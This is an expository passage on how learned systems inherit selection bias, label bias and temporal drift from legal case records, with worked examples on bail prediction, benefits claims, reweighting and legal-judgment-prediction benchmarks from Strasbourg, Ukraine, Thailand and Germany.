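Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. An Alabama official had sued over an advertisement by civil rights leaders, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win libel suits only if the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser contrast the case with a more typical one, in which a newspaper accuses a local official of financial wrongdoing. They think the court would almost certainly have made a different rule if it had been deciding a case like that. Schauer does not claim that the rule is wrong, and he uses such examples to show that the distortion can happen, not how often it does.

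The same bias can make judges change good rules. A rule that gives the right result 99 per cent of the time is usually a good one, but if only the other 1 per cent of cases reach court, judges will think it works badly. Schauer therefore recommends that courts decide early cases narrowly and make a general rule only after seeing more cases.

Schauer and Zeckhauser extend the argument to policy outside the courts. Legislators name statutes after individual victims, such as Megan's Law on sex offender registration. Companies also change their behaviour after verdicts that make the news, and Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee became cooler across America after the McDonald's verdict.

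They also describe a kind of selection that differs from Priest and Klein's. A tobacco company might settle two dozen cases, accept the verdict in a dozen more, and appeal the one in which the smoker had ignored especially obvious warnings. A lawyer for smokers would choose an especially sympathetic client. Both want a favourable rule as well as a favourable result, so the appeals that reach a court may be extreme rather than close. The bias in a file of appeals therefore depends on what the parties wanted, and assuming that every case was close will not correct it.

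### Sherwin, Rachlinski and Shahshahani

Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of this but thinks that ordinary legal practice partly corrects it. A judge who must look for precedents will read about other situations, and if a rule seems harsh in her case, she will usually find at least one earlier case in which it worked well. Searching for analogies helps even more, because the search makes her compare many sets of facts. Sherwin doubts, though, that analogy itself is a special form of reasoning. In one of her examples, a court that has given minerals to the owner of the land above them must decide who owns a cave. Both are underground, but they are relevantly alike only if it is sensible to have one rule for everything under the surface.

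Rachlinski adds in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* that courts see a problem from several sides. A legislature considering a ban on low introductory credit-card rates sees consumers asking for protection from an existing practice. Courts also see lenders suing consumers who haven't paid. Courts in different places try different rules, and lawyers can compare the results.

Rachlinski also compares legislation with overfitting, in which a statistical model follows its data so closely that it predicts new data badly. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal in New York State, and Congress responded with a law on abandoned waste sites. He argues that the law suited Love Canal, where families lived on the site and the one company responsible could afford to pay. At many other sites, some of the responsible companies were insolvent, or the land was rural and didn't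 need such a thorough clean-up. He notes that legislatures have no equivalent of the tests statisticians use to measure how well a model fits.

These replies weaken Schauer's claim about the single vivid case more than his claim about selection. The precedents a judge reads were selected in the same way as the case in front of her, so reading twenty of them won't show her the disputes that settled. Sherwin offers no data on how much searching for precedents helps, and Schauer offers none on how often a case distorts a rule.

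Shahshahani's *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* presents a mathematical model in which a court may bend the law to spare someone a hardship that the existing rules ignore. The court is more likely to do so when the case is important or the facts are close to the border of legality. Litigants can exploit this by choosing which cases to bring. A litigant with only modest influence over the choice of cases leads to better law than random selection would, even if she wants a rule far from the ideal one. A random sample of disputes is therefore not always best for making rules, although it is still the safest basis for estimating how common each kind of dispute is.

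Courts can also spare someone hardship without changing the rule, by limiting a ruling to its facts, dismissing the case on a technicality or leaving the opinion unpublished. An unpublished opinion is missing from the training file. A ruling limited to its facts may be included, but if the record omits the hardship, the network is trained on a label that the recorded features don't account for.

### What changes when a network sees thousands of cases?

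The psychological part of Schauer's argument mostly doesn't apply to a network. No training case has the special influence on it that the current dispute has on a judge, and it doesn't have to treat one person justly while learning a rule for everyone. With 10,000 training cases, each makes up 0.01 per cent of the file. A famous case can still have extra influence if the file contains many copies or retellings of it, because each one counts in training. Developers can largely prevent this by removing duplicates.

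The argument about selection applies fully to networks. Training on 10,000 appeals gives a network a great deal of information about appeals, but another 10,000 would add nothing about the disputes that settled. The several sides Rachlinski describes help only if the file includes them. If it contains lenders' suits but no consumers' suits, the network is trained on only one side. Networks have a test of fit that legislatures lack, but test cases from the same file have gone through the same selection, so they cannot show what it left out.

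How much harm selection does depends on whether the recorded features account for it. Suppose a tribunal publishes few rulings on seafarers, but those it publishes are typical of its rulings on seafarers. The file then has a shortage of seafarers, which a developer can fix by collecting more of their cases. The problem is worse when selection depends on something that is missing from the record and also affects the label. In that situation,

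P(y | x, recorded) ≠ P(y | x),

where x is the recorded features and y the label. Among cases that look identical in the file, the recorded ones had different outcomes from the rest, so collecting more cases in the same way repeats the bias.

### Selective labels and bail

Bail decisions are the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and a network could help by predicting who will fail to return to court. But nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have returned, so outcomes are missing for the people judges considered most dangerous or unreliable. This is called the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a new system on data produced by the decision system it is meant to improve.

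Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. The judge can see which of them have relatives in court to support them, but nobody writes this down. If released, 10 per cent of the 500 with support would miss their court date, as would 50 per cent of the 500 without it. The judge releases 450 of those with support and 100 of those without.

| | Defendants | Would miss court | Released | Released and missed court |
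|---|---|---|---|---|
| With support | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 |
| Without support | 500 | 250 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 550 | 95 |

Of the 550 defendants released, 95 miss court, or 17 per cent. A network trained on them will predict 17 per cent for everyone with this record, but the true figure for the whole group is 30 per cent. Testing the network on other released defendants would confirm the wrong figure. If a court relied on the prediction and released all 1,000, it would expect about 173 missed court dates and get 300.

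The records also reveal only one kind of mistake by judges. They show when a released defendant disappeared, but not whether a detained defendant would have come back.

### Using lenient judges as a test

In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction to get round this problem. It works where courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of cases, and where some judges are more lenient than others.

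Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each receive 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 20 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 70, and 14 of them miss court. To compare a network with the strict judge, the researchers have it pick 20 more defendants to detain from the 90 the lenient judge released, which leaves 70. The researchers know whether each of those 70 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all. If nine of them did, the network would have done better than the strict judge while detaining the same number of people.

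Contraction doesn't require anyone to guess what detained defendants would have done, but it can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's. The network also benefits from that judge's work, since she has already detained ten people, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the file. The comparison therefore tests the network as a second check on her decisions and not as her replacement.

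Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in 2018. Judges had released roughly 74 per cent of the about 555,000 defendants in their data. They trained a program (an ensemble of decision trees, not a neural network) on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. In simulations, the program could reduce missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing missed appearances.

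These two figures depend on the assumption that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The example of the relatives in court shows how this could be wrong. Two other results don't need that assumption. The program also did better than the judges when they were compared by contraction. And judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear. The evidence is therefore strong that judges released many people whose records showed a high risk, but weaker for the exact size of the possible gains.

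Near-random assignment can also help to correct the predictions themselves. For example, it might give three judges comparable defendants. The first releases 70 in every 100 and has eight missed court dates, the second releases 80 and has 12, and the third releases 90 and has 16. Each extra ten releases add four missed dates, so a judge who released everyone would expect about 20 per cent to miss court, compared with 11 per cent among the first judge's releases. This estimate assumes that the trend continues in a straight line, and it is too low if the last ten defendants are much riskier than the ten before them.

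Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the near-random assignment of New York City's bail judges to correct for missing outcomes. They focused mainly on discrimination, which they say arises when people who would behave the same way have systematically different recorded features. Their method measures and removes those differences. The resulting algorithms eliminated this kind of discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they accounted for the unobserved outcomes.

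Courts and offices that don't assign cases at random can't use these methods as easily. If the most experienced official handles all the difficult claims, that official's higher refusal rate may be due to the claims rather than the official.

### Errors inherited from past deciders

A network that learns to copy decisions avoids this selective labels problem, because the decision is the label and every decided case has one. But the decision may have been wrong.

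Random mistakes in past decisions affect a network very differently from consistent ones. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 1,000 valid claims and wrongly refuse 100. In the first office, the mistakes are random. A network that learns the general pattern will grant every claim, and so be more accurate than the officials. In the second, the officials distrust lodgers and refuse all 100 of their claims. The network can learn to refuse lodgers as easily as it learns any other rule. If both offices test their networks on cases with the same kinds of mistakes, the first network scores 90 per cent although it is right about every claim, and the second scores 100 per cent while wrongly refusing every lodger.

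Deleting the feature that identifies lodgers may not help, since a shared address could reveal the same thing. The office also may not be able to find the prejudice by studying its records. As *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains for medical data, a difference between groups may be real or may come from biased labels, and observational data alone can't distinguish the two. The office could test for prejudice by giving officials made-up claims that are identical except that some come from lodgers. It could also ask independent experts to decide a sample of old claims again without knowing the original result. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that a dataset's documentation explain how its labels arose and identify those at high risk of bias, such as labels that depended on someone's discretion.

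Training on outcomes instead of decisions doesn't always avoid the deciders' prejudices. Courts may want to know who will commit a crime, but the available label is usually arrest, which also depends on where the police patrol. A defendant's neighbourhood may help to predict arrest only because police patrol there more often. A network trained to use the neighbourhood would then become better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. Developers therefore can't rely on training to ignore whatever doesn't help, though *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread view that they can, and so should give a risk algorithm all the data they have.

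Schauer argues that selection slows courts in correcting their own mistakes. Once a court adopts a mistaken rule, people whom the rule clearly disadvantages expect to lose, so they settle or don't sue, and the cases that would give the court a reason to reconsider become rare. Sherwin accepts that following precedent and arguing by analogy both preserve past errors, but thinks courts can limit the damage by waiting until several cases have confirmed a rule before treating it as binding. The court's records would show the mistaken rule applied consistently, with few decisions against it, so a network trained on them could not distinguish it from a sound rule that nobody had wanted to challenge.

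## What happens when the cases change after training?

When the cases change after training, a network keeps applying what it learned from the old ones, so its error rate in use can differ greatly from the rate its developer measured. The kind of change determines how much harm this does and whether the old cases can help repair it.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The guarantees of learning theory assume that old and new cases come from one distribution. That distribution is the joint probability of a case x and its label y, and there are two ways to break it down:

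P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

In a *covariate shift*, the mix of cases, P(x), changes, but the right label for each case, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a benefits office that opens a branch in a port will receive more claims from seafarers, though the law on those claims has not changed.

In a *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, so the same case can have a different correct outcome. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant could object to a landlord's notice only in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. If two tenants sent the same email, one in December 2024 and the other in February 2025, only the second objection would be valid. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this amendment in a test of language models.

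In a *label shift*, the proportion of cases with each label, P(y), changes, but cases with a given label look the same as before. This mostly happens when the label records a hidden fact about the case. Suppose 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and an original document is missing from 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 10 per cent of genuine ones. A claim without the document then has a 14 per cent chance of being fraudulent. If fraud rises to 10 per cent of claims and documents are missing at the same rates as before, that chance rises to 47 per cent, but a network trained on the old claims will still output about 14 per cent.

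These shifts can be hard to tell apart in real records, because how a shift looks depends on which features the office writes down. In the earlier example with two filing deadlines, the records omitted occupation. Among claims that arrive between day 31 and day 60, the office should grant about 10 per cent when seafarers make 5 per cent of all claims, and 67 per cent when they make half. A change in the mix of claimants would therefore look like a change in the office's rule to anyone studying the records.

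Adding a feature can also remove a concept shift. If each case includes the date of the tenant's email, its correct label never changes, because the law in force in December 2024 still governs an email sent that month. But every new case then has a date that is missing from the training set, so the office has a coverage problem instead.

### Why the old test score stops applying

Suppose an office trains a network on 2,000 claims, of which 1,900 are routine and 100 are unusual. On new claims, the network misjudges 2 per cent of the routine ones and 30 per cent of the unusual ones. While the mix stays the same, its error rate is

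0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

If the mix becomes even, the error rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

The network's accuracy on each kind of claim has not changed. A test on claims held back from the old file would still give 3.4 per cent, no matter how many the office held back.

The calculation assumes that only the balance between the two groups changed. If the new unusual claims are also stranger than the old ones, the 30 per cent figure is too optimistic.

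### Reweighting the old cases

An office that knows how the mix has changed can make its old cases stand in for the new ones by giving each case a weight,

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

Here a routine claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and an unusual one gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. In a test set of 2,000 claims with the old mix, the network would make 38 mistakes on routine claims and 30 on unusual ones. The weighted error rate is (38 × 0.53 + 30 × 10)/2,000, or 16 per cent. The weights depend only on how common each kind of claim is, so the office gets the right figure before officials decide any new claims.

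The weights can also be used in training. In the file of 95 employees and 5 seafarers, a 30-day deadline made two mistakes and a 60-day deadline made 19. Weighted for an even mix, the two mistakes count as 20 and the 19 count as 10, so the method now selects 60 days, as it did with the equal file. This requires knowing which five claims came from seafarers. Weights may have less effect on a large network, because a network that already fits every training case makes no mistakes on those cases to weight.

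Reweighting makes a file less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (1,900 × 0.53² + 100 × 10²) ≈ 380.

Half of the total weight now rests on 100 claims, so the 2,000 weighted claims give about as much precision as 380 unweighted ones. They measure the 16 per cent error rate to within about 4.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.6 for a random sample of 2,000 claims from the new mix. A clerical error in an unusual claim also shifts the estimate 19 times as much as one in a routine claim.

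The method works only if every kind of claim that occurs now also occurred in the old distribution, because the weight for a missing kind would require dividing by zero. Having a single example is hardly better. If one claim in the file of 2,000 has to represent a kind that now makes up a tenth of all claims, its weight is 200 and the effective sample size falls to about 96.

Reweighting also cannot repair a concept shift. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, makes an unchanged labelling rule a condition of correcting a biased sample. Multiplying the old distribution by the weights gives

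w(x) P_old(x) P_old(y | x) = P_new(x) P_old(y | x),

which has the new mix of cases but still the old labels. A file might contain 400 objections that tenants sent by email before 2025, all labelled invalid. Counting each of them ten times would only make the network more confident in an answer that is now wrong. Removing them would leave it with nothing on emails at all. To learn the new rule, it needs decisions made under that rule, or someone has to relabel the old cases.

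### How much worse can a rule get?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that allows for both kinds of change. For every rule h in the set H that the learning method can choose from,

error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + ½d + λ.

The error on old cases is a rule's true error rate on the old mix of cases, which a test on the old file estimates. The divergence d measures how much the old and new mixes differ, based on how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some share of cases in the old mix and some share in the new one. The largest difference between those shares, over all pairs of rules in H, is ½d. λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that a single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H is accurate on both old and new cases, and the old cases are a poor guide to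 the new ones.

In the deadline example, H contains two rules, a 30-day deadline and a 60-day deadline. They give different answers only for claims that arrive between day 31 and day 60. These claims make up 21 per cent of the old mix and 30 per cent of the new, even mix, so ½d is 9 points. The 30-day deadline has an error of 2 per cent on the old mix and 20 per cent on the new one, a total of 22 points. The 60-day deadline has errors of 19 and 10 per cent, a total of 29 points. The smaller total, 22 points, is λ. The bound for the 30-day deadline is therefore 2 + 9 + 22 = 33 per cent, well above its actual error of 20 per cent on the new mix.

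Now suppose the office records occupation, so that H also contains the correct rule, which has a separate deadline for each group. That rule makes no mistakes in either mix, so λ falls to zero. The correct rule and the 30-day deadline differ only on seafarers' claims between day 31 and day 60, which rise from 2 per cent of claims to 20, so ½d is now 18 points. The bound for the 30-day deadline becomes 2 + 18 + 0 = 20 per cent, which equals its actual error rate in the new mix.

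An office can estimate the divergence without deciding any new cases. It mixes old and new cases and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier is wrong half the time, the two sets look the same and d is zero. If it misplaces 30 per cent of each set, ½d is 40 points. Strictly, the classifier can only sort cases by whether two rules in H disagree on them.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels for the new cases, though. Suppose that a fifth of tenants' objections arrive by email, both before and after the German amendment, and that a network applied the old law perfectly. Its error on the old cases is zero, and the divergence is also zero because a comparison of the old and new emails would show no change. But any single rule gets the emails wrong in one period or the other, so λ is 20 points. The network's actual error on the new cases is also 20 per cent.

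Both examples use exact percentages. With real data, the divergence has to be estimated from samples, and the theorem adds an allowance for this that is often very large. The allowance is about 57 percentage points for rules with a VC dimension of only 10 and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each period. The bound is therefore more useful for working out what could go wrong than for predicting an error rate. Tian's (2024) lecture notes give a related bound with one term for the changed mix of cases and another for the changed labels, under the name "posterior drift".

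### Random tests and time-ordered tests

For years, the usual way of testing networks hid how much courts' cases change over time. Researchers split their cases at random, so a network could train on decisions from the same month as its test cases, and sometimes on near-copies of those cases. When a network is in use, every new case comes after the training cases.

In 2020 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling predicted violations at the European Court of Human Rights with simple models based on sequences of words. Average accuracy was about 75 per cent, but it fell to between 58 and 68 per cent when they trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. In *PILOT* (2024), Cao, Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a neural network, BERT, on more recent cases from the same court. Its micro-F1 score, which pools the predictions for all the articles of the Convention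 and has a maximum of 1, was 0.796 on a random split and 0.677 on a chronological one. The network did as well on test cases as on training cases with the random split, but six points worse on test cases with the chronological split.

*ChronosLex* (Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) measured how much the age of the training cases matters by splitting each training set into an older and a more recent half of equal size, then testing models trained on each half on later documents. The recent half gave better results on all six tasks. For predicting which articles applicants to the Strasbourg court would invoke, it scored 75.0 against 70.5 for the older half, again in micro-F1 but out of 100. For predicting which articles the court would find violated, the difference was under two points, less than the variation between runs. Training on the whole set gave better results than training on either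 half, so the older cases still helped.

Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard had attributed most of the drift in legal texts to label shift, meaning changes in how common each label is. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh and colleagues compared documents with the same label and found that their vocabulary changed too. The older half differed more from the test documents than the recent half did, which label shift alone wouldn't produce. But a change in vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean the law has changed, and they note that proving a concept shift at the Strasbourg court would require nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find.

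### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

The largest drop comes from Ukraine. For *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) collected about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008 to 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea; 2014 to 2021; and 2022 to 2026, after the full-scale invasion. A network had to predict from the facts section of a decision whether the court granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

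The scores are macro-F1. For each label, one first works out the *precision* (of the cases to which the network gave this label, the share that really had it) and the *recall* (of the cases that really had this label, the share the network found). Their F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, here multiplied by 100. It prevents a common label from hiding failures on a rare one. If 90 claims in 100 succeed, a network that grants everything is 90 per cent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 47. Guessing at random among three equally common labels scores about 33.

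The table gives the results for XLM-R Large, a multilingual network with 560 million weights.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| 2014–2021 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The network trained on the oldest decisions lost 27.2 points on the newest, which left it not far above guessing. Roughly 9 of those points reflect harder cases, since the newest decisions were harder for every network and even the one trained on decisions from that period scored only 59.1. The other 18 or so reflect training on the wrong period.

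The network trained on the newest decisions did about as well on the oldest ones as the network trained on those old decisions. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive, meaning that new laws bring new terms and procedures while most of the old ones remain in use. The asymmetry between the two directions suggests a failure of coverage, in which the later decisions contain kinds of case that the earlier ones lack. If courts had mostly reversed their answers to the same questions, performance would have dropped by similar amounts in both directions, since a network trained on the new answers would get the old cases wrong. Some of the paper's examples of new material, such as charges of collaborating with the enemy, are criminal and can't explain results from civil and commercial courts.

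Two attempts to make the networks more robust didn't solve the problem. Versions first trained on a large collection of legal texts lost only 11 or 12 points, but they started from much lower scores. Training first on Swiss judgments raised a smaller network's scores in all three periods, but the drop from the oldest period to the newest stayed at about 21 points.

There are several reasons for caution. The paper is a preprint by one author. Ovcharov extracted the labels by matching patterns in the text, a method checked on 273 documents. If courts changed their standard phrases, the labels may be less accurate in some periods than in others. The label shares also differ between the sets. Dismissals are 22 per cent of the oldest decisions but a third of the others, which may partly explain why dismissals were the hardest label to predict across the gap. Two of the paper's tables also give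 different scores for the same networks on their own periods, 67.1 and 68.2 for one and 64.4 and 67.2 for another. Discrepancies this small can't explain a 27-point drop, but they make differences of two or three points hard to interpret.

The networks were also not very good. A much simpler method, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 within the three periods. Ovcharov suggests that this method benefits from using the whole text, including phrases that state the outcome, whereas the networks use only a few hundred words. If the text contains such phrases, part of the task is finding the outcome rather than predicting it. But the word-counting method still lost 27.9 points between the oldest and newest periods, so the drop isn't limited to weak networks.

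In a companion study, *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability*, Ovcharov (2026) used 396 million citations, rather than outcome labels, to try to predict which articles of the Ukrainian codes a decision would cite from the others it cited. The score is 1 when the right article comes first in the list of predictions, a half when it comes second, and so on. For a fixed set of articles, the average score fell from 0.43 to 0.29 over 20 years. It held steady at about 0.40 in criminal procedure but fell from 0.35 to 0.15 in civil law, around the time of a judicial reform in 2017. How fast training cases go out of date therefore depends heavily on the area of law.

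### Damages in Strasbourg

War and occupation make Ukraine an extreme case. A benchmark from September 2026 shows a milder shift at the European Court of Human Rights. When the court finds a violation, it can award money for suffering and distress, but it has no published formula for the amount. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) collected 14,575 judgments to train and test systems that predict these awards. They trained the systems on judgments up to July 2019, chose between versions using those from the next two and a half years, and ran the final test on the 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026.

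The judgments used to choose the best version had a noticeably different mix of cases from the later ones used to test it. The share of judgments with an award of zero rose from 25.1 per cent in the earlier period to 32.9 per cent in the test period, and the share with several applicants rose from 36.1 to 45.8 per cent. Cases related to Russia and Ukraine were also unusually common in the later years.

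To separate the effect of a changed mix of cases from the effect of time passing, Pu and colleagues selected 1,000 test judgments whose mix matched the older cases in features such as these. The table compares them with the other 1,897. Each figure is the average gap, in euros, between the predicted and actual award.

| Method | Matched to the older mix | Other test judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the median training award | 9,752 | 11,668 |
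| CatBoost (decision trees) | 8,143 | 10,797 |
| ModernBERT with extracted case features (a neural network) | 8,404 | 10,955 |

Both trained systems and the constant guess made larger errors on the unmatched judgments, so some of those awards were harder to predict. A fairer comparison is how much each system improves on the constant guess. CatBoost, the best system overall, reduced the error by 17 per cent on the matched judgments and by 7 per cent on the unmatched ones. The neural network reduced it by 14 and 6 per cent. Training on older cases therefore helped about half as much once the mix of cases changed.

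Pu and colleagues didn't also test on a random split, so the benchmark can't measure how much accuracy was lost to time alone. The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation. Both inflation and changes in the court's practice can produce a gradual concept shift, in which the same injury leads to a different sum. The systems receive the year of the judgment as an input, but none of the training cases shows what the court awarded in 2024.

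### Amended statutes

A new statute can change the right answer to a case. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that 50.7 per cent cite law that parliament or the government has since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1 per cent for the Supreme Court. In a 2014 case there, a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a network that learned from this case would now give the wrong answer to anyone in the claimant's position.

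Only some of these amendments produce a concept shift. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 language models the facts of decided cases and either the text in force at the time or the current text, then graded the answers from 0 to 10. With the current text, the models scored an average of 0.45 points lower where the rule itself had changed, but no lower where only the wording had changed. The 50.7 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of decisions that are out of date for this reason, and the real share could be much lower. None of the 53 legal benchmarks they surveyed graded whether a model had applied the right version of the law.

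Prior and colleagues tested how a model answers legal questions when the law has changed since its training. With help from a language model and legal experts, they wrote 115 questions whose answers depend on changes to German statutes after November 2024. Without any documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome in 40 per cent of them, even though many were yes-or-no questions, which guessing would get right half the time. It never received full marks for its reasoning, and it almost never declined to answer. When a search system supplied the provisions in force on the date of the facts, the model reached the correct outcome in about 83 per cent of the questions.

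Newer training data wouldn't have been enough, because courts often have to apply old law. A driver's blood test in March 2017 must satisfy the rules of March 2017, even if the judgment comes after the rules changed that August. On 113 questions of this sort, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct outcome 35 per cent of the time without documents and about 80 per cent of the time when given provisions selected by date. With general web search it reached 64 per cent, and across the models tested, search worked worse for older facts than for recent ones. A system that judges cases therefore needs the date of the facts as a feature and access to more than one version of the law.

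Old law can also dominate a model's answers when the model has had time to learn the new law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law. They scored between 80 and 100 per cent on questions about how contracts are formed, but 70, 60 and 50 per cent on ten questions about an amendment of 2018 and related developments. The proposed explanation is that decades of earlier rulings outweigh the newer material in training. That is plausible, but with only ten questions, one answer changes a score by ten percentage points, and the amended topic may be harder. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, covers 31 types of statutory change and found significant limitations in all five judgment-prediction models it tested.

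### Overruled precedents

When a court overrules a precedent, the old decisions remain in the training data with labels that are now wrong. Suppose a court has refused a certain type of claim 400 times, then overrules those decisions and starts granting 20 such claims a year. After one year, a network trained on all these decisions, without dates, would estimate the chance of success at 20/420, or about 5 per cent. Although the right answer changed on the day of the overruling, the new decisions would take 20 years to match the old ones in number.

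The remedy is to delete or relabel the 400 cases, which requires identifying them. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether language models could identify overruled cases, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which a later decision expressly overruled an earlier one. Each model received the full text of the later decision and had to name every case that decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding in 73 per cent of the tests, and GPT-5 succeeded in 71 per cent. GPT-5's success rate was 82 per cent for decisions since 1954 but 35 per cent for the 17 decisions before 1882.

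Those were the leading models of mid-2025, and later ones may well do better. But the test was also easier than the real task, because Zhang and colleagues left out cases that the court had only limited or criticised. When later courts narrow a precedent step by step, there is no single date on which its label becomes wrong.

### Retraining

Once new decisions exist, a developer can train on them, but there are usually few at first. Using only the new cases gives a network too little data, while using everything lets the old cases outvote the new. Ben-David and colleagues analysed a compromise in which training minimises

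α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases),

where α is between 0 and 1. The quantity minimised can differ from the true error on new cases by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so old cases do less harm the more they resemble the new ones and the higher α is. But a high α also makes the result depend more on the accidents of a small sample. In experiments on judging whether texts were favourable or unfavourable, an intermediate α worked better than using only the old data, using only the new, or counting every example equally.

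The *PILOT* system applies the same idea to individual precedents. It retrieves similar past cases to help judge a new one and divides each case's similarity by a number that grows with the case's age. An old precedent must therefore be a closer match to count as much as a recent one. The complete system scored 0.715 on the chronological test, compared with 0.675 for BERT alone. This gain is about a third of what BERT lost in moving from a random split to a chronological one, although part of it comes from using precedents at all rather than from discounting old ones.

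Another method is to keep training the same network on each new period. In Ovcharov's study, XLM-R Large gained 19.0 points on the newest decisions after training on all three periods in chronological order, and it did slightly better on the oldest decisions than it had at the start. When trained in reverse order, it lost 12.2 points on the newest decisions. These results come from two chronological runs and one reverse run. After chronological training, the score on the newest decisions was about 61, barely higher than the 59.1 of the network trained on that period alone, so the main benefit is having one network that works for every period. The experiments don't include training on all three periods shuffled together, which would show whether the order helped.

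In the *ChronosLex* experiments, training on one period at a time in chronological order beat ordinary training on three of the six tasks and did worse on the other three, including both based on the Strasbourg court. It apparently did worse because the network fitted the latest cases too closely. Mixing some stored older cases into each round raised the score for predicting violations from 65.9 to 68.6, compared with 67.0 for ordinary training. When the researchers retrained every year and tested on the following year, the advantage over ordinary training was about one point.

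Retraining can account for a change only after it has shown up in decisions. After a statute changes, months may pass before the first disputes under it reach judgment, and the early ones may be unusual. Until those judgments arrive, the network has no correct labels to learn from, so somebody has to add the new law some other way or stop using the system for the affected cases.

### When the system changes the cases

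Using a network can change the cases it later receives, an effect researchers call performative prediction. In Priest and Klein's model, disputes go to trial when the two sides disagree about their chances. If both sides consult the same network, their estimates move closer together and more disputes settle. The disputes that still reach court are those in which someone had a reason to distrust the prediction, so the next training set contains few cases that were easy to predict and many that the network may have got wrong. Settlements would also move towards the predicted sums, whether or not those were fair. Pu and colleagues say that nobody should use their benchmark for "settlement anchoring", advising applicants or informing court decisions.

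Claimants adapt as well. If an office's network tends to grant claims that mention a medical letter, their advisers will learn to mention one, and the mention will become a weaker sign that a claimant is ill.

The labels can change too, if officials rely on the network when they decide. Suppose it wrongly refuses 30 of 100 valid claims, and the officials who review its answers correct only ten of them. The other 20 are recorded as refusals. A test against those records would show an error rate of 10 per cent instead of 30, and retraining would teach the network that the 20 refusals were right. An office can limit this by having officials decide a random share of claims without seeing the network's answer, and using those decisions for testing and retraining.

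## How well do language models judge legal and moral cases they have not met?

Language models often judge new variations on familiar cases correctly, though probably less often than their scores on published tests suggest. Researchers have done little testing on new kinds of case, partly because it is hard to know what would be new to a model trained on so much text.

### What pretraining changes

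Guarini's network had only 59 cases to learn from. A language model has a large head start. In *pretraining*, a developer takes a vast collection of text from books and the web and trains a network to predict each word (or piece of a word) from the words before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

−[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_T | w₁, …, w_(T−1))],

where w₁ to w_T are the words of a passage and P is the probability the network gives to each. The total is small when the network gave high probabilities to the words that really came next. The developer usually then trains the model further to follow instructions, so that anyone can describe a case in plain words and ask for a verdict.

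To predict words well, a language model must represent passages similarly when they tend to occur in similar contexts. It therefore has a measure of similarity before anyone trains it on labelled cases. This may help with Guarini's example of a rape and an enslavement, which his network had no basis for treating as similar. Many books and articles discuss both as violations of a person's freedom, so a pretrained model can represent them as alike. The pretraining text may also contain many cases of a kind that is missing from a benefits office's file.

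But this measure of similarity comes from all kinds of writing, including novels, news reports, repealed statutes and the law of other countries. Two claims may be worded almost identically but differ in the one fact that decides them.

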